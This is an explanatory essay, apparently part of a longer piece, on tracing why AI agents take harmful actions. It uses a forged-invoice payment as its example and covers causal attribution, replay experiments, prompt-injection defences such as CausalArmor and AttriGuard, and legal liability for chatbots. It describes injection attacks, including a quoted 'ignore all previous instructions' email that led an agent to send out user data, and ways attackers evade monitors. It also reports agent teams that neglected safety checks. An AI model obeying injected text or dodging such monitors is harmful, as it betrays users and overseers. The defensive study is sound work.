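Tracking a copied value is much easier than tracking what led the model to act. Software can compare text to confirm that the account number in the ledger matches the one in the extraction service's reply, but it can't trace the decision to overwrite the old number this way because there is no corresponding text to match.

The position paper concedes that because a language model mixes everything in its context, the only safe assumption at present is that its output depends on all of it. The paper lists possible solutions, such as estimating how much information an output carries about each input or studying the model's internal workings, but treats the problem as open. Costa and colleagues cite a method that looks for a smaller set of messages that produces a similar response, but leave it out of FIDES for simplicity.

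CaMeL and FIDES avoid the problem by restricting what the decision-making model can read. If that model never saw the invoice, an investigator can rule out the invoice's wording as the cause of its decision without studying the model. This guarantee weakens when the task requires the agent to respond to what it reads.

Suppose the isolated model in FIDES answers one question about the invoice: has the supplier changed banks? A forger needs only a "yes" to get the agent to start updating the ledger. Costa and colleagues reason that a yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, and I agree, since an attacker can't fit new instructions into one bit. The label on the answer would not stop the forger's update, though a rule on the account argument could.

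The formal guarantee Costa and colleagues prove has the same limit. It covers explicit flows, in which data moves from one place to another, but not implicit flows, in which data affects which call the agent makes. They argue that blocking both would prevent almost any useful work after the agent had read protected data. PACT likewise excludes attacks in which outside text persuades the model to call a dangerous tool with harmless-looking arguments. If a hidden instruction made the invoice agent delete a supplier's record using a supplier number from the employee, every argument would have a trusted source.

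Wang and colleagues add, in their survey of agents' traces, that information can influence an action without justifying it, as when a false item in memory causes an action. At step 5, the label would establish that the new number came from the invoice, but even a genuine invoice would be a poor reason to change a supplier's bank details. The label also wouldn't establish that the invoice's wording caused the agent to change them. To test that, an investigator has to reword the invoice, rerun the step and see whether the agent still overwrites the account.

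## Change one step and run the task again

The chain of authority and the data labels narrow down what could have influenced the overwrite, but they don't show what would have happened if one of those influences had been different. Rewording the invoice and rerunning step 5 is a small experiment that tests this.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who claims an agent acted because of something in its history should support the claim with an experiment that restores the system to a point before the action, changes only the part of the history that the explanation names, and lets the same agent continue. A person or model reading a finished transcript can't tell a cause from something that happened alongside it. Few researchers run this experiment. Two language models classified notes on 41 papers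 about agents' failures. One found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of change:

| Change to the history | Example from the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | Replace the false account number with the supplier's real one |
| Change the apparent source | Present the same number as coming from the employee |
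| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the invoice's covering note with an unrelated one |
| Introduce an error | Put the false number into a run that went well |

The apparent source of a claim can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, other researchers moved the same wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. This changed the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

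The investigator also has to choose where to restart. If they restart after step 5 and correct only the agent's context, the ledger will still hold the false number, and they would wrongly conclude that the invoice didn't cause the outcome. They have to restart before step 5 or correct the ledger too.

### The but-for test

The simplest causal test is whether the outcome would have happened without the suspected cause. If replacing the forged account number with a genuine one makes the agent pay the right account, the forgery is a but-for cause of the loss. The lack of an approval rule is also a but-for cause if adding the rule to a copy of the ledger stops the payment.

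The result depends on what replaces the suspected cause. Deleting the whole invoice would prevent payment even if the invoice were genuine, so this can't show whether the forgery mattered. The investigator should change only the account number to test the forgery, and delete only the hidden instruction to test its effect.

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose the fraudster also sent an email announcing the supplier's "new bank details", and the mailbox search at step 1 returned it. Either the email or the forged invoice would have led the agent to overwrite the account. Write I = 1 if the invoice is forged, M = 1 if the email is present and L = 1 if the company loses the money. Then

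L = max(I, M)

With both the invoice and the email present, L = 1. Removing the invoice leaves L = max(0, 1) = 1, and removing the email leaves L = max(1, 0) = 1. Neither removal changes L, so both score zero and the loss appears to have no cause.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes is a but-for cause of the victory. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote is a but-for cause, because changing any one of them would not change the winner.

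### Repairs to the test

The most influential repair comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*. They allow the investigator to test a cause under a contingency, which means setting some other facts differently first. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, A is a cause of B if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B both happened.
2. There is a contingency under which changing A prevents B. With A left as it was, B must still happen under that contingency, even if any of the facts on the path from A to B return to their actual values.
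3. A contains nothing superfluous.

In the example with two messages, the investigator first removes the email. The loss then depends on the forged invoice, so the invoice is a cause. Removing the invoice first instead shows in the same way that the email is also a cause.

The second condition matters when one cause produces the outcome before another can. Suppose the agent overwrote the account because of the invoice, then opened the email, saw that the ledger already had the new number and did nothing. The email would have been enough to cause the loss, but it didn't cause this one. To show this, the causal model must include a separate variable for whether the email prompted an overwrite, which in this case is "no". The investigator removes the forged invoice, leaves the email in place and holds that variable at "no". The agent then doesn't overwrite the account and no loss occurs, so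 the email fails the second condition. In Chockler and Halpern's version, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and only the first rock to arrive breaks it.

A model that contains only the two messages and the loss would count both messages as causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that the answer depends on the model and considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model better describes the world. For the invoice, a trace of what the agent did after each message would support the more detailed model.

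According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Pearl and Halpern have revised the definition several times, and dozens of papers have tried to improve on it.

Chockler and Halpern extend the definition from a yes or no to a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that have to change before the outcome depends on this cause. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch before a given voter's vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the simple model of the two messages, removing one message makes the other decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2.

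The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the effect among the causes by adding them one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each changes the outcome. If the invoice comes first, it produces the whole loss and the email adds nothing. If the email comes first, the reverse is true. Each message therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 of the loss.

The two measures agree here but differ when both causes are necessary. Suppose the agent would overwrite the account only if the invoice and the email both gave the new number, so that L = min(I, M):

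| Case | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either message is enough | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both messages are needed | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Shapley values add up to the total effect, so a company can use them to divide a loss between two suppliers. The degree of responsibility is more useful for prevention. A degree of 1 means that blocking the message would have prevented the loss by itself, while 1/2 means that the company would also have had to block one other message.

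None of these measures depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what a person believed before acting. The employee's instruction is a but-for cause of the loss, because the run would not have happened without it. But if the employee believed there was a 1% chance that the instruction would cause such a loss, the degree of blame is 0.01. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what a person should have known. If the finance department had circulated a warning about forged invoices that morning, the employee's degree of blame would be higher.

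### Rerunning an agent from a chosen step

These definitions assume that the same causes always produce the same outcome. An agent's choices vary from run to run, so a single rerun shows little. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents open-source software that compares failure rates instead. The software keeps every step before the chosen one as recorded, makes one change, and runs the task forward many times. It then reports how much the rate of bad outcomes changed, with a confidence interval. The change can be a different action, tool result or model, or an edited context. The software can also change nothing and let the model choose again at that step.

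Letting the model choose again can make an earlier step appear to matter more than it did. Suppose the agent, faced with the forged invoice, overwrites the account in three runs out of ten, and nothing else in the run varies. If the investigator restarts from the overwrite at step 5, the loss occurs in 30% of the reruns instead of 100%. Restarting from the mailbox search at step 1 also gives 30%, because the agent faces step 5 again later in each rerun, so the search appears to matter as much as the overwrite. Restarting from step 7 gives 100%, because the false number is already in the ledger.

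Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, here step 5, and calls it the point of commitment. This rule identifies the agent's last chance to avoid the loss, but it can't show whether the forgery mattered. To find that out, the investigator has to replace the attachment and run the task again.

Shah's software also estimates Shapley values by sampling. In an artificial task that failed only if two steps both went wrong, it gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero. The values should have added up to 0.91. This is a useful check, but it only covers a failure that needs both causes. Shah reports no test in which either of two causes would be enough. The artificial tasks were also much simpler than a real agent's work.

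*CausalFlow* (2026) instead tries to repair each step. A language model writes several minimally corrected versions of a step, and the software reruns the later steps with each version. The step scores 1 if any version turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise. This helps a developer who wants a repair, but it can mislead an investigator. Typing the correct account number into the payment at step 8 would rescue the run, so step 8 would score 1 even though the error came from an earlier step. Because one success is enough, trying more versions also raises the chance that a step scores 1 by luck.

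Other methods skip the rerun. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model corrects the suspected steps and then predicts how the run would have ended. This takes little compute and transfers no money, but the result is one model's guess about another system's behaviour.

### Scores from the model's own probabilities

Another method uses fewer resources because it retests only the model's choice of tool call, without running any tools. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token, so software can calculate how likely the model was to write a particular tool call in a given context. The investigator changes the context and checks how much the probability of the call the agent actually made changes.

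Let y be the call, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the components of the trace before it, such as the user's message or a tool result. The adding method reveals the components in order and scores each by how much it raises the log-probability of the call:

add(cᵢ) = log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

The leave-one-out method starts from the full context and scores each component by how much the log-probability falls without it:

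leave-out(cᵢ) = [log p(y | all components) − log p(y | all except cᵢ)] / length of y

Dividing by the number of tokens in the call makes calls of different lengths comparable.

Leave-one-out is a graded but-for test and has the same weakness. At step 5, the false account number is in the context twice, once in the attachment and once in the extraction service's reply. Suppose the probability of the exact overwrite call is 0.0001 before the agent opens the attachment, 0.2 after it and 0.25 after the reply. The adding method, using natural logarithms, gives the attachment log(0.2/0.0001) = 7.6 and the reply log(0.25/0.2) = 0.2. If removing either one from the full context lowers the probability only slightly, because the model can copy the number from the other, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. The adding method avoids this but gives nearly all the credit to whichever copy came first.

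*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) uses the adding method to find an influential component, then gives each sentence within it a two-part score. "Drop" measures how much removing the sentence lowers the log-probability, which tests whether the sentence was necessary. "Hold" compares the log-probability given the sentence alone with the log-probability given the full context, which tests whether the sentence was sufficient. Hold can therefore detect a sentence that leave-one-out misses because another sentence repeats it.

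In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email about a project. The email contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and send out the user's address data, and the agent complied. The method ranked the email first among the components and the injected instruction first among the email's sentences. In another case, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

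Across all the cases, 94% of the method's top-ranked sentences were ones that all five human annotators had marked, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. But Qian and colleagues built only eight traces, all with one model, Llama-3.1-70B. The scores also measure only the second stage, after the method has chosen the component.

### A larger test

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger test. Its benchmark has 1,351 traces from AgentDojo and two settings of Agent3Sigma, another agent-security benchmark. Each trace has one component marked as the main cause of a chosen action, which may be a step in the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal. For 1,349 of the traces, the researchers checked how often each method ranked the marked cause first. The table also separates traces where the cause came immediately before the action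 from those where it came earlier.

| Action | Method | All | Cause immediately before | Cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in the user's task | Adding | 62% | 100% | 47% |
| Step in the user's task | Leave-one-out | 37% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | Adding | 34% | 41% | 30% |
| Unsafe action | Leave-one-out | 54% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | Adding | 15% | 18% | 13% |
| Refusal | Leave-one-out | 70% | 95% | 45% |

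The adding method does better on the user's task, and leave-one-out does better on unsafe actions and refusals. But an investigator can't choose between them by the type of action alone, because the dispute may be about whether an overwrite was part of the task or an unsafe action.

Every result is worse when the cause is further back. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out falls from 85% to 37%. The perfect scores in the first two rows mean little, because the methods usually had only the operator's rules and the user's instruction to choose from. The distances in the benchmark are also short, averaging two to four components depending on the group of traces. In the invoice run, the attachment is three steps before the overwrite and six before the payment.

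Some unsafe traces also have labels for the steps that spread an attacker's influence and the steps that carried out the harm. Leave-one-out was much better at finding the steps that carried out the harm. In the AgentDojo traces, its three highest-ranked components included 80% of these, but only 23% of the steps that spread the attacker's influence. For the invoice, this suggests that leave-one-out would find how the payment was handled more easily than how the forgery got in.

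Language models produced the labels, with checks, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some traces have other plausible explanations. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a labeller's reading of the trace. It would provide stronger evidence about causes if someone had removed each marked component, rerun the agent and confirmed that its behaviour changed.

### Using the scores to stop an action

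Software can also run these tests before an action takes place. CausalArmor, which Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, developed at Google, steps in when an agent proposes a sensitive call such as a payment. A small stand-in model calculates leave-one-out scores for the user's request and for each tool result. CausalArmor flags a tool result S if

score(S) > score(user's request) − τ

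The company sets the margin τ, and a higher value flags more results. Another model then removes instructions from the flagged text, the software hides the agent's reasoning after that text, and the agent chooses its action again.

Kim and colleagues tested this against an attacker who could read the conversation and plant instructions in a shop's product catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. In runs without an attack, the agent completed 71.0% of tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 1.38 times as long. Kim and colleagues still warn against using CausalArmor as the only protection, partly because an attacker could spread the influence over several texts so that no single one has a high score. That attack would exploit the same weakness as the two forged messages.

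*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent make its choice a second time, with the outside text rewritten to keep the facts but weaken anything that could work as a command. If the agent proposes much the same tool call again, the call goes ahead. The second run uses the original history up to that point, so earlier random differences can't affect the comparison.

AttriGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but it reduced the agent's usefulness by about 3% and roughly doubled the number of tokens used. When attackers knew the defence and kept adjusting their text, 6.6% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for competing defences. He and colleagues exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action, so AttriGuard probably wouldn't stop step 5 if the employee had asked the agent to copy whatever bank details the invoice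 gave.

Both systems treat influence from outside text as a sign of an attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 pairs of cases. In each pair, a value that the action needed, such as Alice's account number, came from the user in one version and from a legitimate tool in the other. The action, its effect and the user's permission stayed the same, yet getting the value from the tool moved the score towards "attack" in all 24 pairs, with both models used for scoring. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

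The unauthorised actions still looked more suspicious on average, so the score carries some information. But with a threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm, it caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other. CausalArmor's code was unavailable, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its score from the published description.

They also ran AttriGuard itself on the matched actions. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised ones and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But in a separate live test on 14 tasks with conflicting outside text, it cut the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and after 12 of them the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and in those cases the user never got the authorised result.

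A high influence score at step 5 would therefore be evidence that the invoice caused the overwrite, but it couldn't show whether the employee had authorised the agent to take bank details from invoices.

### Why runs are hard to repeat

Replay tests the outcome itself, but an investigator can't send another 48,000 euros to run the test. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses mock tools. A common alternative is to record each tool's response during the original run and return it whenever the agent makes the same call again.

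Recorded responses work only while the agent stays on its original path. If the agent in the rerun asks the employee about the new account, there is no recorded answer. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran episodes live, 52 of 56 model calls came after the agent had left its original path, which left only about one comparable call per episode. Once the agent leaves that path, the investigator needs a simulated mailbox, ledger and bank, and has to trust that they behave like the real ones.

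A recording also preserves the tool's errors. If the extraction service misreads one scan in ten and misread this one, every rerun will contain the misreading. This works for testing how the agent reacts to a false number, but not for estimating how often the whole system would go wrong.

Even an exact copy of the files may not be enough to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and confirmed that the restored copies were identical to the saved ones. With a 5% tool failure rate, the continuation from the copy differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states. With a 20% failure rate, it differed in 20 of the 24. The copies left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

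Five copies of the same state always matched in that test, so comparing copies would have missed the problem. The final results also matched every time, because the program retried each failed call until it succeeded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed script instead of a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often such differences would mislead an investigation of a real agent. They recommend first rerunning the task unchanged and reporting how often the rerun matches the original.

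The language model also adds variation, even at temperature zero, a setting at which it always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Shah attributes this explanation to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

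Companies that run their own models can avoid much of this. Shah found that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced all 34 calls they tried on a server they controlled, but none of the four they tried on a hosted service. The hosted sample is tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed.

Even with exact replay, one rerun shows only one way the edited task could have gone. Once the investigator edits the invoice, the model reads different text, and the same random numbers no longer lead to the same choices. If the money then goes to the right account, the edit may have prevented the loss, or the result may be due to chance. To tell which is more likely, the investigator has to run both versions many times with different seeds.

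### How many runs it takes

Suppose the loss occurs in 90% of reruns with the original invoice, and the investigator wants to know whether removing one sentence lowers this to 70%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs in each condition:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.8. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 62 runs with the sentence and 62 without it.

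The investigator needs a separate set of changed runs for each candidate step. A 30-step run has 29 steps before the last, so testing them all takes 29 changed sets and one shared unchanged set. At 62 runs per set, that is 1,860 runs. Even if none of the 29 steps matters, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag one or two of them on average. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require more runs.

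Tracing the data first greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If it narrows the candidates to the four steps before the overwrite, testing them one at a time takes 62 × 5 = 310 runs. To find causes that work together or could each have been enough alone, every combination has to be tested, which takes 62 × 16 = 992 runs.

The size of the effect matters even more. By the same formula, distinguishing a 90% rate from an 80% rate takes 199 runs per condition, while distinguishing 90% from 10% takes about five. A few reruns could confirm that the agent almost always obeys a hidden instruction, but it would take hundreds to show that a polite covering note made the overwrite slightly more likely.

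## Name who answers before the task begins

A company might pay for hundreds of reruns after a serious accident, but it probably wouldn't after every wrong payment. If the forger copied a genuine invoice, the real supplier is still owed 48,000 euros and shouldn't have to wait for an investigation to get it.

If the company decides before the run who will answer for the results, the supplier has someone to turn to, and the company can pay first and investigate later. This fourth approach also covers harms for which even a perfect investigation would find no one at fault.

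### Harm without a decisive step

Suppose a company has 130,000 euros in its account and has to pay 40,000 euros in wages on Monday. Its policy lets the invoice agent make any payment below 50,000 euros without approval. On Friday the agent pays three genuine invoices of 40,000 euros each. That leaves 10,000 euros, and on Monday the bank rejects the wage payment. Each invoice payment was within policy, and any two of them would have left 50,000 euros, enough to cover the wages.

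This is diffuse causation, which Reid and colleagues describe as harm that emerges from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. They conclude that investigators can attribute it only to all the participants together. The causal tests in the previous section support the same conclusion. Each payment is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and its Shapley value is a third of the harm. The last payment is no more to blame than the others, because the agent could have paid the invoices in any order with the same result.

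Naming an owner in advance establishes whose job it was to write any rule that turns out to be missing. An investigator might say that the real cause was the lack of a rule about the account balance. That diagnosis is useful, but people can find a missing rule behind almost any loss, and they would still have to ask who should have written it.

Helen Nissenbaum described a similar problem in a 1996 essay on accountability in a computerised society. She identified four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers. One is the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to attribute moral responsibility to any of them. The others are the excuse that software always has bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer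 and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applies the same framework to machine learning.

Many hands and diffuse causation often occur together, but the first is about how many people contributed to an outcome, such as whoever set the 50,000 euro limit and whoever connected the agent to the bank, and the second is about how many steps did. If one careless manager had made all the decisions behind the missed wages, it would be clear who was responsible, even though no single payment would be decisive.

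### Owners, approvers and the powers they need

Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. Someone should answer for the agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that limit it. They point out that dismissal and liability deter people but not agents.

A company can divide this accountability among several roles. For the invoice agent, the division might look like this:

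| Role | Who might hold it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | Head of accounts payable | The agent's configuration and the payments it makes |
| Control owner | Ledger administrator | The checks the ledger applies to changes |
| Approver | A second finance employee | Each change of bank details they approve |

The roles have to cover the whole process. If nobody is responsible for choosing and testing the extraction service, three people could still blame one another for a misreading.

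Reid and colleagues argue that reviewers must also be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to a tool and roll back actions that are not yet final. Without these powers, a reviewer can approve actions but can't meaningfully intervene.

Time also limits how many changes a reviewer can check. If confirming bank details takes a five-minute phone call, one person can confirm about 90 changes in a 7.5-hour working day. An agent could easily request more. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Once the agent exceeds it, the company should slow the agent down, pause less important work or add reviewers. They also recommend slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A delegation token can record who approved a change, but this test shows how reliable the approvals are.

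### What courts and legislatures have decided

Internal roles determine who has to explain a loss within the company. An outsider who has lost money depends on the law.

An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

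Nobody established why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, and the airline didn't explain what kind of system it was. The tribunal could still decide the case, because it only had to ask whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision is limited because it rests on negligence, so a company with evidence of careful testing might have won.

A German case dealt more directly with the problem of an unknown cause. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, told a user that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had a specialist qualification. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company and has published the May 2026 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could determine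 whether the answer came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination of these.

The court held the company responsible anyway, because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could influence how it communicated. As proof, the judges pointed out that after the complaint the company had the chatbot changed so that it could no longer make such claims. The court ordered Aesthetify not to repeat the claims or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach, and to pay 260 euros towards the association's costs. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June, and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

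*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, says the two cases may be signs that courts are effectively holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning without proof of fault. That reading goes further than the reasoning in *Moffatt*, and the German case was about stopping false advertising rather than compensating a loss. DLA Piper found no similar US decision as of June 2026.

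In another German case that month, a court attributed the AI summaries in Google's search results to Google. ASIS International reports that the court found that a warning to check the answers did not protect the company. Google said it would appeal.

All these cases concern information people got from software. The same question arises when an agent takes an action, such as moving money, and here legislation goes further than the courts. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The section therefore rules out one defence but doesn't determine which defendant pays, so a company that wants to shift part of the loss to a supplier still has to investigate the cause.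 In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive brings AI systems under strict liability from 9 December 2026, according to the website Agent Liability.

Courts may also apply agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. They add, in a passage quoted in Willison's *AI and Liability* (2026), that companies able to escape liability by blaming faulty AI would have a reason to replace human professionals with software.

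Under agency law, a company can be bound by actions it did not permit. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law, distinguishes actual authority, what the company allowed the chatbot to do, from apparent authority, what the company led customers to believe the chatbot could do. Delegation tokens record only actual authority, so a company might have to honour an agent's promise even if the tokens show that the agent had no permission to make it.

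It is less clear who counts as the deployer when one company supplies an agent and someone else uses it. Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of unlawfully accessing Amazon's computers through a shopping assistant in Perplexity's browser. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity, Wilson Sonsini reports in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, says the court thought Perplexity was unlikely to be liable because users operate the assistant. The judges also noted that almost no case law covered how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

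The ruling concerned a law against computer intrusion, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent loses someone's money. Lawyers interviewed for Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) expected people harmed by an agent's break-in to sue the company that created the agent. They thought those people might also be able to sue the company that deployed it or the company whose systems it broke into. For now, a company that wants certainty about who is liable has to get it from its contracts.

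### Responsibility in a team of agents

Another reason to name one person is that when everyone shares responsibility, each may leave a problem to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among AI agents.

In one task, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project manager agent divided it among eight coders. Each setup was run about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

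With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with the other two models. In a second task, a news recommender, avoiding misinformation conflicted with attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

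To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage over the team was 24.1 points. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, it fell to 3.9, so they accounted for 84% of the advantage. On the recommender, they accounted for only 16%, and that result was not statistically significant.

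Even the 84% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers assigned the setups at random but only observed whether agents tested and fixed the program. Something else, such as how well a run was going, could have affected both the agents' behaviour and the final score.

The effects of changing the setup are more reliable. The table shows the average improvement in the safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

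| Setup | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any file, including other coders' work. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the task. On the sepsis task, the lead raised the score by 79 points with Mythos Preview and made no difference with Opus 4.1. Using the lead and the document together worked most consistently.

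Other ways of assigning responsibility were less effective. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Neither did requiring them to report concerns to the project manager, or having agents review each other's work.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about human accountability. The safety lead was a role in a prompt, so it can't compensate a patient or lose its job, and the experiment had no human owner. The result shows that assigning responsibility can change what agents check and repair, but it doesn't show that naming the head of accounts payable as the responsible person would make an invoice agent safer.

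The design of the role is more likely to carry over. The lead could see the whole system and had the authority to change it. A human owner who can't inspect the agent's work or change its permissions has only the title. The result also matters less for the invoice run, because one agent carried out every step and couldn't leave the problem to others.

### Control, blame and repair

The Hamm judgment suggests that it can be fair to make the head of accounts payable answer for the extraction service's misreading, even though that person can't see inside the service. Aesthetify controlled the conditions under which the chatbot answered, even though it did not control each answer. Likewise, the finance department chooses the service and decides what the agent may do with its results.

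This is a good reason to hold the company responsible to outsiders, but a weaker reason to blame an individual owner, who may have inherited both the service and a contract that someone else signed. The company can try to recover its loss from the service's provider, but it will probably have to show that the service misread the invoice. It would then still need to establish what caused the error, which is harder when the evidence belongs to another organisation.

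A named person may also take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Press reports focused on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

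In the invoice run, the nearest people are the employee who typed the instruction and, if the company requires approvals, the colleague who clicks "allow". An approval rule could formally make that colleague the crumple zone, because their signed approval would be on record. According to an article on AIhub, people in this position also do much of the corrective work that prevents failures, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. If the approver catches 19 forged invoices but misses the twentieth, the company may remember only the miss.

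Naming someone in advance can reduce this danger as well as create it. Managers have an interest in blaming someone junior after a loss, but before the run they can still choose the person who controls the agent's permissions and budget. A company can test its choice by asking whether the named person could have stopped step 5 with the information and time available. If not, the company has named the wrong person or given the right person too little power.

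The remaining objection is that knowing who is liable doesn't show what to repair. Aesthetify told the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and added a filter that removed the word from its answers. That stopped the false claims in the lawsuit but didn't explain why the chatbot had made them. Both sides agreed that the company's texts contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The website had advertised specialist qualifications held by other doctors at the company, so the chatbot may have confused those doctors with the directors. If so, it could make a similar mistake about something else.

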